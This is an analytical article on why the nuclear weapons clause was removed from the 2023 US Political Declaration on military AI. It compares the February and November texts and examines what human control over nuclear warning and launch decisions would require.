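# The removal of the nuclear weapons clause from the US Political Declaration on military AI in 2023

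## The declaration and the states it was meant to win over

In February 2023 the US State Department published a declaration on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). One of its twelve statements called on states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November, when other governments began to endorse the declaration, the text had been revised and no longer included the nuclear clause. There is no known official explanation for the removal.

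Nuclear weapons were always a small part of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Most of its statements concern ordinary good practice, such as legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" covers intelligence analysis, decision support, payroll and promotions as well as weapons. Both men work at the Pentagon, and Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration.

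### A declaration in place of a treaty

A political declaration is a public statement of shared commitments that governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. No parliament has to ratify it, and the states behind it can change it by agreeing on new wording. Steene and Jenks stress that this one does not change the endorsing states' duties under international law. Those states promise to put the measures into practice, to say publicly that they have joined, to release "appropriate information" about how they carry the measures out, and to keep talking to one another. Nobody checks whether they comply. On the day of the launch, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, complained that a state could endorse the principles and then break them with impunity (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive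 but Inadequate*, 2023). He was right, but the same is true of every political declaration, and governments still use them because a public promise at least gives others something to hold a state to.

The alternative under discussion in 2023 was a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments had been discussing such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and from 2016 in a formal group of experts. The group works by consensus, so a few objectors can block any result. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey of these talks for the American Society of International Law, describes a clear majority of states in favour of a binding text and a group that could not agree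 even on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The United States opposed a binding text, holding that the existing law of war applied to these weapons and that states needed guidance on how to follow it. In May 2023 the United States and six partners offered draft articles along those lines, but the group did not adopt these or any other draft. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026.

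The American position also had a military reason. Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023) points out that air defences such as Patriot and Aegis have had a fully automatic mode for decades, because commanders feared attacks with more missiles than people could track. A broad ban might have covered systems already in service. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, was also thinking about future systems. In December 2023 he said that AI routinely beat human pilots in air combat trials, since the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react. For similar reasons, the United States has consistently resisted any single fixed threshold of human control for autonomous weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts.

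Whether the declaration was also meant to head off a treaty is a matter of interpretation. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association traced its motive to pressure for a ban in the expert group. Ousman Noor of the campaign Stop Killer Robots went further and called it an attempt to "radically undermine" the treaty effort. State Department spokesman Vedant Patel gave a milder account in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, where he spoke of beginning to build an international consensus around responsible behaviour. These accounts are compatible, since a government that opposes a ban has an obvious interest in getting its own norms accepted first. On either account, the declaration needed other states' support, because with only the United States behind it, it would have been another statement of American policy.

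### From the Pentagon to The Hague

The declaration drew its content from several of those earlier policies. An advisory board to the Pentagon proposed a set of ethical principles in 2019, and on 24 February 2020 the department adopted five of them: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant human oversight combined with self-diagnosis, so that a system running out of control would stop. NATO adopted very similar principles in October 2021. The Pentagon incorporated its own principles into a memorandum and then, in June 2022, into an implementation plan.

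On 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration appeared, the Pentagon issued a revised version of Directive 3000.09, its governing policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. There are large exceptions, since certain defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt from review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the restrictions in cases of urgent military need.

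Apart from its nuclear clause, the February declaration grew out of defence-department rules for software and weapons. Its phrase about "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias comes almost word for word from the Pentagon's principle on equity, and Steene and Jenks cite the directive's reviews as an example of the senior oversight that the declaration calls for. The nuclear clause came from nuclear diplomacy. It repeated a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022 at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop noted at the time that the new directive, unlike the declaration, did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

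Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control and international security, launched the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted together. About 2,000 people attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023*. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the summit to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked its government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas Jenkins presented a political declaration. She told the delegates that it could be "a focal point for international cooperation", Corder (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*, and she invited all states to join.

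The summit also produced its own text, which is easy to confuse with the declaration because both appeared on the same day in the same building. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points and is open to companies, universities and civil society as well as governments. Its supporters agree to share good practice, encourage national strategies on military AI, keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions, and continue discussions. It contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

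Some 57 governments joined the call to action, including the United States, China, Britain and France. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* and the American Society of International Law's survey both give that figure, but reports from the day gave 60, and the Dutch foreign minister said more than 60. The hosts had not invited Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were notably absent from the list.

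By supporting the call to action, those 57 governments had not endorsed the American declaration. Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra kept the two separate in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023). He thanked Washington for its initiative as a response to the call to action and promised it Dutch support, but did not go as far as signing. More than eight months later, at the end of October, no endorsing state had yet been announced. The nuclear clause may not explain the difference between 57 names and none, because the call to action was also vaguer on nearly every subject and its hosts had gathered the governments to agree on it.

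### Nuclear command and the states with a stake in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to its forces. AI could be used at several points before a launch. Warning software could sift satellite and radar data and flag what looks like a missile. Planning software could assemble a picture of the crisis or compare options for a leader who has minutes to choose. Communications software could route messages around damaged links or detect intruders in the network. A person might still make the final decision in every case, but would rely on information that a machine had selected. The classic example, which predates modern AI, is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the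 system had malfunctioned and held back the alarm; he told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations, even though most nuclear-armed states now accept that a human should stay "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person decides it should.

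Nine states have nuclear weapons or are presumed to. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The others are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which neither confirms nor denies its arsenal. Nuclear-armed governments generally accept language that presents them as careful custodians, provided it does not constrain their forces or expose how their command systems work, but they differ on much else. The United States, Britain and France had already committed in writing to human control, and Britain had urged the other nuclear-weapon states to do the same. The Arms Control Association's entries for China, Russia, India and Pakistan are all based on statements from 2024 or later. Russia objects to the vocabulary as much as the substance. In December 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into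 international agreements because international law does not define them. Pakistan, by contrast, has urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle of human control.

Umbrella states have no nuclear weapons and rely on an ally's for their defence. They include most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They probably want any nuclear language to assure them that the ally keeps its weapons under firm human control, without casting doubt on the deterrent or stirring up an argument about it at home. This is an inference from their defence policies, not from anything they said about the declaration.

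The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, bans the possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons. Its parties, which include Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, want any text on nuclear weapons to move towards abolition. A rule about how leaders should decide to use these weapons can look to them like acceptance that leaders may use them. Some of these governments also disagreed with Washington over autonomous weapons, and Austria, Mexico and New Zealand are on the Arms Control Association's list of states that had proposed negotiating a ban on them. Spain, a NATO member under the US nuclear umbrella, is on the list too, so it only partly overlaps with the TPNW's membership.

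The remaining states, a large and mixed group that includes Singapore, Morocco and Argentina, have no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed protector and no membership of the TPNW. Nearly all of them belong to the NPT, under which the five recognised nuclear powers undertook to pursue disarmament, and many want more disarmament. But a sentence on nuclear command placed no obligation on their own armed forces, and they probably judged the American declaration mainly on its other contents.

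### From August 2022 to November 2023

- **August 2022:** France, Britain and the United States present a joint working paper, dated 29 July, at the NPT review conference. It commits them to human control over nuclear employment, the military term for the use of nuclear weapons.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration makes a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of US nuclear policy.
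- **25 January 2023:** The Pentagon issues the revised Directive 3000.09.
- **16 February 2023:** Jenkins launches the declaration in The Hague, with twelve statements, one of them on nuclear weapons. The REAIM summit issues its separate call to action.
- **3 August 2023:** A US diplomat, Aud-Frances McKernan, promotes the declaration at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as a "launch pad" for dialogue among endorsing states.
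- **30 October 2023:** The American Society of International Law's survey appears, still describing twelve statements and no endorsing states.
- **1 November 2023:** Vice President Kamala Harris announces the first endorsing states during a visit to London.
- **13 November 2023:** Steene and Jenks publish a commentary with the full revised text. It has ten measures, none of them on nuclear weapons.
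- **Later count, November 2023:** The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) names 45 endorsing states besides the United States.

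## What the February clause asked of states

The nuclear clause was a single sentence, second in the February list of twelve, between statements on legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. It said that states "should maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and ...". *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, reprints the whole list and the only two definitions the drafters supplied, for artificial intelligence and autonomy. The drafters defined none of the words in the nuclear clause, so a government that wanted to comply would have had to decide for itself what counted as "control" or "critical".

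The clause does not mention AI. It applies to AI because it is part of a declaration that uses the term for machines doing anything that would otherwise take human intelligence, which is broad enough to cover some very old software. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, traces AI techniques in nuclear command back to the Cold War, when the programs followed fixed rules. Both superpowers automated parts of their early-warning systems to give officials more time to think, found that the systems were prone to false alarms, and concluded that people had to verify the data. The clause therefore largely described what the older nuclear powers already believed they were doing.

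### The wording, piece by piece

All twelve statements open with "States should", which is mild wording. On the day of the launch, The Washington Times (2023) quoted a State Department statement describing the declaration as "non-legally binding guidelines describing best practices". For a government that endorsed the declaration, these recommendations would have become something closer to commitments.

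The drafters joined "control" and "involvement" with "and", so mere presence should not be enough. An officer who watches a screen and forwards whatever appears on it is involved in the process, but control presumably requires at least the power to check the result and stop it from going further. It is unclear how much checking amounts to control. The question matters because people can come to trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Saltini ran crisis exercises with experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and found this bias, notably among the younger participants. It was far from universal, since many players preferred traditional systems to AI when they had the choice.

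The clause covered "all" actions that were "critical", but each state could decide for itself which actions those were. Payroll for missile crews would plainly not count. Missile warning probably would, because the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists detection, warning and attack characterisation (judging what kind of attack is under way) among the five "essential functions" of nuclear command and control. The others are planning, conferences between decision-makers, receiving and executing presidential orders, and directing forces. A program that only cleans up the radar picture before the warning crew sees it is harder to classify. A government could call it routine, although an error at that stage would affect every later step.

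The word "informing" gives the clause most of its reach. A rule about launch decisions alone would begin to apply when a leader picks an option, but this clause also covers the radar tracks, intelligence assessments and briefings on which the leader relies, and the people and equipment that carry out the decision. It does not expressly cover the decision itself. The drafters evidently assumed that a human would make it, and it would be unreasonable to read the text as leaving that open.

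The word "sovereign" adds no duty. It probably reassured governments that the decision remained theirs, with no say for allies or international bodies. An editorial by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, left the word out of its paraphrase with no obvious loss of meaning. The editorial also had states "continue to maintain" human control, which implies that they all already did. The word "employment" limits the clause to the use of the weapons. It does not cover building warheads, deploying missiles or changing alert levels, except where one of these informs a decision about use.

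### Where the sentence came from

The idea predates the February clause. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on the technology, recommended a clear public statement that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* proposed including the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review and pressing Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to make the same one. The commissioners thought the statement described existing policy, since a Pentagon handbook already required the president's explicit authorisation.

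The commissioners argued for announcing the pledge, even though nobody could verify it, because they saw a prisoner's dilemma. Each side might automate its command system for fear that the other was doing so, which would leave both less safe. A pledge would reduce that fear. The commissioners conceded that this would not work on every government, because some leaders may trust machines to carry out launch orders more than they trust their own officers. They applied the rule only to authorisation. In a footnote, they wrote that AI *should* assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, where it might eliminate false detections.

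Britain made its own pledge in June 2022, when the government promised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That qualification openly left room for AI in those systems. In the same passage, the government weighed the danger of escalation at machine speed against the hope that better modelling could prevent miscalculation. The word "political" places control with the country's leaders but leaves open what the weapons' operators do. *Nuclear Weapons* (Pollard, 2026), a defence minister's written answer to Parliament, repeats the pledge almost unchanged.

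The sentence that the State Department used in February 2023 appears in none of these. Its earliest known source is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for the NPT review conference of August 2022. The two texts are identical from the word "maintain" onwards. In the working paper, which never mentions AI, the sentence is the seventh of nine measures for reducing the risk of nuclear war. The measures around it concern time for leaders to deliberate in a crisis, "persistent positive control" over the weapons to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations, and secure lines between capitals. Alongside these measures, the sentence reads as a safeguard against haste and malfunction of any kind, and it became a rule about AI only when the State Department moved it into the declaration.

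Two months after the working paper, the Nuclear Posture Review kept the middle of the sentence and changed both ends. It replaced the three governments' "sovereign decisions" with decisions by the President to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment, which is more exact because it names the person who decides and covers the order to stop as well as the order to start. It also replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", which is less exact than it looks. The Arms Control Association quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise each target. A satellite that watches for launches does not attack anything, so the definition has to be stretched to fit the "informing" half of the sentence.

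The sentence's context in the review gives some idea of its intended meaning. It closes a passage arguing that American forces can withstand a first attack, that redundant sensors would characterise the attack correctly, and that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. Nine pages later, the review lists "advanced decision support technology" among the planned improvements to nuclear command. The Pentagon apparently thought it could buy more software to inform decisions while still keeping a human in the loop for that task.

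### Three uses of AI in one crisis

Suppose a country's satellites pick up a cluster of heat sources. One AI system classifies the data as a missile attack. Another ranks the possible responses for the country's leader, and a third passes the resulting launch order to the submarines. The table gives a natural reading of each wording. No government has published an official reading at this level of detail.

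| Wording | AI classifies sensor data as an attack | AI ranks response options | AI passes on a launch order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021: only humans authorise use | Permits; a footnote encourages it | Permits | Permits, once a person has authorised the launch |
| UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022: "human political control" | Permits | Permits; unclear if leaders depend on it heavily | Permits if leaders keep control; unclear whether they must be able to cancel |
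| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, August 2022, and the February clause | Restricts: people must control critical warning steps | Restricts; unclear what control of a ranking means | Restricts: people must control critical steps in transmission |
| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022: human "in the loop" | Restricts; unclear what "in the loop" means for a sensor | Restricts; unclear in the same way | Restricts, and covers an order to stop as well |

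A false alarm from the classifier could frighten a president into a launch without breaking the Commission's rule, because a human would have authorised the strike. The British pledge would also have been kept, because political leaders would have been in control throughout, although badly misinformed. Only the August 2022 sentence and the two later wordings based on it apply to the alarm itself. They do not forbid the software, but they require that someone be able to compare its alert with other evidence and hold it back, which is roughly what Petrov did in 1983. They leave open whether an officer who confirms the alert within seconds, using the same data as the machine, has exercised control. Participants in Saltini's exercises wanted a separate warning system that did not draw on the same AI data, but none of the wordings requires one.

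The ranking program is the most awkward of these uses because its influence is hard to see. A leader who takes the top option from a list has formally made the decision. But drawing up the list is surely an action critical to informing that decision, so under the February clause people would have to control it. Perhaps it is enough that military staff set the criteria and can add or remove options. Yet many modern AI models are opaque even to their developers, and a general who cannot explain why one option ranks above another has only limited control over the ranking. Saltini reports that players in the exercises seemed more willing to trust an AI recommendation when it matched what they already believed. A ranking might therefore do the most damage when a leader is already inclined to escalate. If a government using such a program claimed to comply with the clause and a critic disagreed,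 the text would not settle the dispute.

All of the wordings would probably allow software that relays a launch order around damaged links, with officers authenticating the order at both ends. If the software turned the order into a launch with no crew in between, it would still satisfy the Commission's rule, because a person had authorised the use, but not the February clause, because "executing" includes the steps after the decision.

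Saltini notes that Cold War planners generally saw a case for automation in command and control only where the human decision-makers were physically incapacitated. All the wordings seem to rule out a system that would send launch orders by itself after an attack had killed the leadership, but a determined government could argue that its leader had authorised the launch in advance by switching the system on. The Commission's wording is the most open to that argument because it deals only with authorisation.

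### From a pledge to a standard

In an August 2022 working paper, the United States and two other governments wrote "we will", but in its February 2023 declaration the United States wrote "States should". The commitment became weaker in form but much wider in scope, because the working paper had described the conduct of its three sponsors, whereas the declaration was open to every state. The declaration also omitted the working paper's introductory phrase, "consistent with long-standing policy", which would have made no sense for countries that had no such policy or, in most cases, no nuclear weapons.

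Others had already hoped to spread the idea. The working paper offered its nine measures as examples of what the review conference could endorse, and both the Commission and the British government had wanted other nuclear-armed states to follow suit. As far as the public record shows, the United States was the first to put this sentence into a general code of conduct for military AI and invite states without nuclear weapons to sign up to it along with the rest of the code.

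The clause required nothing in practice of most of those states, but a few NATO allies are a partial exception. The Nuclear Posture Review describes their part in the alliance's nuclear mission, including a move to F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Their crews could have to execute a decision on nuclear use, so their governments might have had to work out how the clause applied to the aircraft's software.

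The clause would have been a substantial commitment for Russia and China, but three rivals had chosen its wording, in a paper whose opening paragraph condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions". Neither country adopted it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, was still asking both for a statement to match the American, British and French one, which by then he described more narrowly as a commitment that humans, and never AI, would make the decision to use nuclear weapons (The Japan Times, 2024). Dean's version is easier to explain and agree to than the 2022 sentence, but it leaves out "informing" and so doesn't cover the classifier or the ranking program.

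### How the clause went down in February 2023

The nuclear weapons clause immediately drew far more press attention than its small share of the declaration would suggest. Corder's Associated Press story, in the version TribLive carried, highlighted only two of the twelve points, including this one. The Washington Examiner called it a "cardinal proposal" and based a headline on it.

Some of the coverage misread the clause. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* opened by describing a provision that would keep the technology from "any involvement" in nuclear weapons employment. In the clause, "involvement" refers to humans, whose participation it requires without excluding AI. Further down, the same article quotes the sentence correctly and concludes more modestly that giving AI a "significant role" in strategic weapons would be too risky. Most readers will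 have remembered the headline, which refers to eschewing AI for nuclear command and control.

The clause did not bar AI from nuclear systems, and the documents behind it make it very unlikely that anyone meant it to. The commissioners of 2021 wanted AI used in early warning. The British made their pledge on the assumption that AI might enter strategic systems, and the Pentagon described plans for new decision-support technology in the same document in which it promised to keep a human in the loop. A ban would have required the United States to remove software from systems that had relied on automation for decades, and there is no sign that anyone in Washington proposed this.

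Nextgov's *State Department Proposes International Principles for Responsible Military AI* (2023) erred slightly in the other direction. It described human control of autonomous systems that oversee sensitive operations such as nuclear weapons. This is right that people and machines would work together, but the clause does not refer to autonomous systems in charge of nuclear weapons, and a reader might infer that the State Department had approved of them. The Washington Examiner came closer, reporting that AI should not control "actions critical" to the use of nuclear weapons. Its paraphrase drops the clause's reference to informing, but the story used Petrov as an example, and his job was to inform others of a warning, not to decide whether to launch.

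Expert comment on the clause itself was sparse and mostly friendly. Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, praised the declaration on Twitter as a building block for international rules. DefenseScoop quoted her as welcoming the assurance that there would "ALWAYS be positive human control over any nuclear weapons". Her summary overstates the clause, which covers decisions to use nuclear weapons and gives no general assurance about the weapons themselves. The 2022 working paper had addressed positive control in a separate item on accidents and unauthorised detonations, which the State Department did not carry over. Kahn also hoped that states beyond NATO and America's closest intelligence partners would endorse the declaration, particularly those leading AI development.

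Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, had already told DefenseScoop's reporter that giving autonomy to nuclear command and control would be "crazy". Few people in Washington would have disagreed, which helps explain why the clause caused little argument there. Michael Klare had asked for more in a report for the Arms Control Association the week before the launch, calling for American, Russian and Chinese officials and technical experts to meet and consider limits on any automated decision-making device tied to nuclear command systems. These limits would have applied to the devices themselves, whereas a state could satisfy the February clause by keeping people in charge of them.

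## How the text changed between February and November 2023

The February text had twelve statements, and the text that governments endorsed in November 2023 has ten measures. The drafters did not merge any statements, although Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, described the revision as consolidating twelve principles into ten. Ten of the February statements have a direct counterpart in November, and one of these is identical. The drafters moved the statement on continued discussions out of the list and into the promises at the end. The nuclear clause is the only one of the twelve that they removed completely.

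### The two lists compared

The table follows the order of the February text, which Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted. The letters come from the U.S. State Department's November text.

| February statement | November counterpart | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reviews | B | Slightly weakened: "effective steps" became "appropriate steps". Added: states should consider using AI to protect civilians |
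| 2. Human control over nuclear decisions | None | Deleted |
| 3. Senior oversight of "all" high-consequence AI | C | Mixed: officials must oversee "effectively and appropriately", but "all" is gone |
| 4. Adopt, publish and implement principles | A | Weakened: no duty to publish |
| 5. Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E | Weakened: human judgment deleted |
| 6. "Deliberate steps" against unintended bias | D | Hardly changed: now "proactive steps" |
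| 7. Auditable methods, data and documentation | F | Strengthened: also transparent, though only to "relevant defense personnel" |
| 8. Training for people who use or approve AI | G | Strengthened: training must also address automation bias |
| 9. Explicit, well-defined uses | H | Unchanged |
| 10. Testing across the life cycle | I | Hardly changed: monitoring is now one way of keeping safety features intact |
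| 11. Ability to detect problems and shut systems down | J | Weakened: these abilities are now examples of safeguards. Widened from "serious failures" to all failures |
| 12. Continued discussions, including on exports | Closing commitments | Moved; exports deleted |

The introduction and the definition of AI also changed. The U.S. State Department's February introduction addressed the law only for AI in armed conflict, which had to accord with humanitarian law. The November version added that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, whether or not there is a war. In the February definition, quoted by DefenseScoop, the examples of what such machines do ended with "taking action". The November list ends with "generating recommendations", a phrase that fits well with a program that ranks options for a leader.

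Some of the deletions changed less than they seem to. Under the February text, a state would have had to write and publish its own principles, whereas in November it adopts "these principles", which are already public, and separately promises to release "appropriate information" on how it applies them. Outsiders lose the chance to compare national documents, but they still have a standard to quote. Under the deleted export language, states would only have discussed how the practices might apply to sales of military AI, so deleting it removed no export control. But it was the only one of the twelve statements that touched on what happens to a system after its maker sells it to another army.

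The looser wording on shutting systems down is easier to defend. The declaration covers even payroll software, so it can hardly require an off switch for every system, and Steene and Jenks explain that safeguards should be stricter where failure would have more serious consequences. They also acknowledge that the new transparency is limited, since people outside a country's defence establishment gain no right to inspect anything.

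Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, published the closest comparison of the two texts in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). He judged the changes he listed, apart from the nuclear one, to be either improvements or exceedingly minor. He wrongly reported that the new text had dropped the commitments to continue discussions and to win over other states, both of which appear in its closing commitments. His list also omits the deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not an improvement and arguably not minor.

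### What became of human judgment

In February, Nextgov named sound human judgment and a formal chain of command as two pillars of the guidelines. By November, only the chain of command was left. The word "human" (not counting "humanitarian") appeared in only two of the twelve February statements, the nuclear clause and the statement on appropriate care. The drafters cut both uses, and none of the ten November measures contains the word.

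The introduction calls for accountability and places the use of AI in operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control". This wording is the same in both versions and is mainly about who answers for the result. A commander could send drones over an area with orders to attack any armoured vehicle they detect, with nobody looking at the targets for the next six hours. The chain of command would still be intact, because an identifiable officer gave the order and would have to answer for the result. The wording does not settle whether anyone exercised judgment over a particular attack.

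The deleted phrase would not have firmly settled it either, because "appropriate levels" of judgment could be low and each state would have decided what was appropriate. But it did require some judgment. Its removal is odd because the phrase is the US government's own and appears in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which applies it to the use of force. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have tended to prefer "meaningful human control", and some may have been unwilling to endorse an American alternative. That is a guess, as no public source explains the deletion.

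The November text's measure on training says that people who use or approve the use of military AI must understand it well enough "to make appropriate context-informed judgments on the use of those systems". Taken literally, this is a duty to train people so that they can make such judgments. Steene and Jenks read it more strongly, as meaning that operators and commanders *must* make them. A defender of the November text could argue that the measure makes up for the loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the drafters cannot have written it as a replacement for that phrase, since the February text already contained "context-informed judgments" alongside it.

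The two phrases also apply at different points. Judgment "on the use of" a system most naturally means deciding whether to switch it on, where, and for what. The officer with the drones makes that judgment when he picks an area without civilian traffic, and he need not make another when a drone picks a vehicle. The reference to automation bias does imply that someone looks at the output and might wrongly accept it, so the measure fills part of the gap. A military that has assigned someone to check the output should train that person to judge it critically, but the measure does not require it to assign anyone.

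### Whether nuclear systems are still covered

The drafters deleted the only mention of nuclear weapons, but they did not add an exception for them. The measures apply to "military AI capabilities", and nothing in the definitions limits these to conventional forces. In the same article that notes the removal, Kahn reads the declaration as covering all military uses of AI. A US fact sheet, quoted by Steene and Jenks, describes norms that apply "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), from the Pentagon's news service, includes the fusion of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data among military AI capabilities. Software that combines satellite and radar data to warn of a missile attack fits that description closely.

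The November text is better read as covering nuclear systems, though as far as the public record shows, no endorsing government has confirmed or denied this reading. Deleting a special rule normally leaves the general rules in place, and a government that wanted nuclear systems exempt could have asked for a sentence saying so. A government could argue that the general measures do not cover nuclear weapons because the negotiators removed them from the text to leave the whole subject to other forums. The drafting history makes this argument somewhat plausible.

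### The attack-warning program under the November measures

What would the surviving measures require of the program that classifies satellite data as a missile attack? Quite a lot.

Few military programs have higher consequences than a warning program, so senior officials would have to oversee its development and deployment. As Steene and Jenks point out, that measure does not cover use. American practice shows how demanding such oversight can be. In a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official for emerging technology, describes the reviews under Directive 3000.09. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve an autonomous weapon at each of the two reviews. Those reviews would not automatically apply to a warning program,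 because it is not a weapon, and an endorsing state could choose a lighter procedure. Even approval by the most senior officials would be of little help during a false alarm.

The training measure is more useful when a warning crew has to judge an alert. The crew would have to know when the program tends to be wrong, and practise resisting the urge to agree with it. In this respect, the November text is better for nuclear safety than the February text, whose general training statement did not mention automation bias. It is less clear whether the measure covers heads of government. A president who acts on an alert arguably "uses" the system, but many leaders seem unlikely to complete the training.

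The government would also have to give the program an explicit, well-defined use. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a State Department official, said the rule was meant to keep militaries from buying an AI application and then using it for something it was not designed to do. For instance, militaries should not use a program built to tell missile launches from forest fires to estimate, in a crisis, how many warheads are on the way. His colleague Mallory Stewart conceded in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that the rule "sounds very basic", but she pointed to lawyers whom courts had fined for filing ChatGPT briefs with invented cases. The endorsing states assigned defined uses, testing and safeguards to a dedicated working group led by the United States and Bahrain.

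The testing measure is the hardest to apply to an attack-warning program. Steene and Jenks say that tests should be more rigorous the worse a failure would be, so this program would need very rigorous tests. But no country has sensor data from a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to rely on test launches and simulations. Kahn warns that AI systems can perform flawlessly in test environments and then falter in real conditions. A government could do all the testing that the measure requires and still not know how the program would behave in a real attack.

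The last of these measures calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour. An off switch makes sense for a drone that has gone astray, but with a warning program, the crew would first have to realise that the alert was false, and switching the program off during a crisis might leave the country less able to detect an attack. The safeguard does not have to involve a person. Steene and Jenks cite automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which they value for reacting faster than people can.

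These measures would probably produce a better program and a better-prepared crew, but they don't require a crew at all. A government could define the program's intended use as sending alerts straight to the leader's screen, test it for that use, have a minister approve it, train the leader's staff and install an automatic cut-out. It could then reasonably claim to have followed all ten measures. Only the nuclear clause would have required people to control the alert before it informed a decision, and to control the steps that carry out a launch order.

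The deletions of the nuclear clause and the general phrase on human judgment reinforce each other. In February, appropriate care included "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even without the nuclear clause, a critic would have had a strong objection to removing people from nuclear warning, because nobody could seriously maintain that the appropriate level there was zero. Under the November text, a critic could still object that removing them is not "appropriate care", but could rely only on the word "appropriate". Had the drafters removed only the nuclear clause, a weaker version of the rule would still have applied to nuclear forces without mentioning them.

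### What is known of the redrafting

No draft from the months between the two versions appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell when the negotiators dropped a given phrase, which government asked for the change, or whether anyone tried to soften the nuclear clause before it was removed.

The drafters are only partly known. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from the university to which Horowitz later returned, credits him with writing the declaration. Steene and Jenks say that a number of civilians and officers in the two US departments were responsible for it, "along with allies and partners". That phrase is the closest thing to an official acknowledgement that other governments contributed to the text. Depp goes further and attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words, as one would expect when so many countries have to agree, but he does not say how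 he knows.

The wording offers some support for his account. The change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias is small, but it is the clearest sign of the allies' influence in the document. "Deliberate steps" is the Pentagon's phrase, and "proactive steps" is NATO's; Steene and Jenks quote the two side by side. NATO members had already agreed to "proactive", and someone evidently preferred to keep it. Depp took the change as a sign that states wanted to fix bias before it appears, but the NATO wording is a more mundane explanation.

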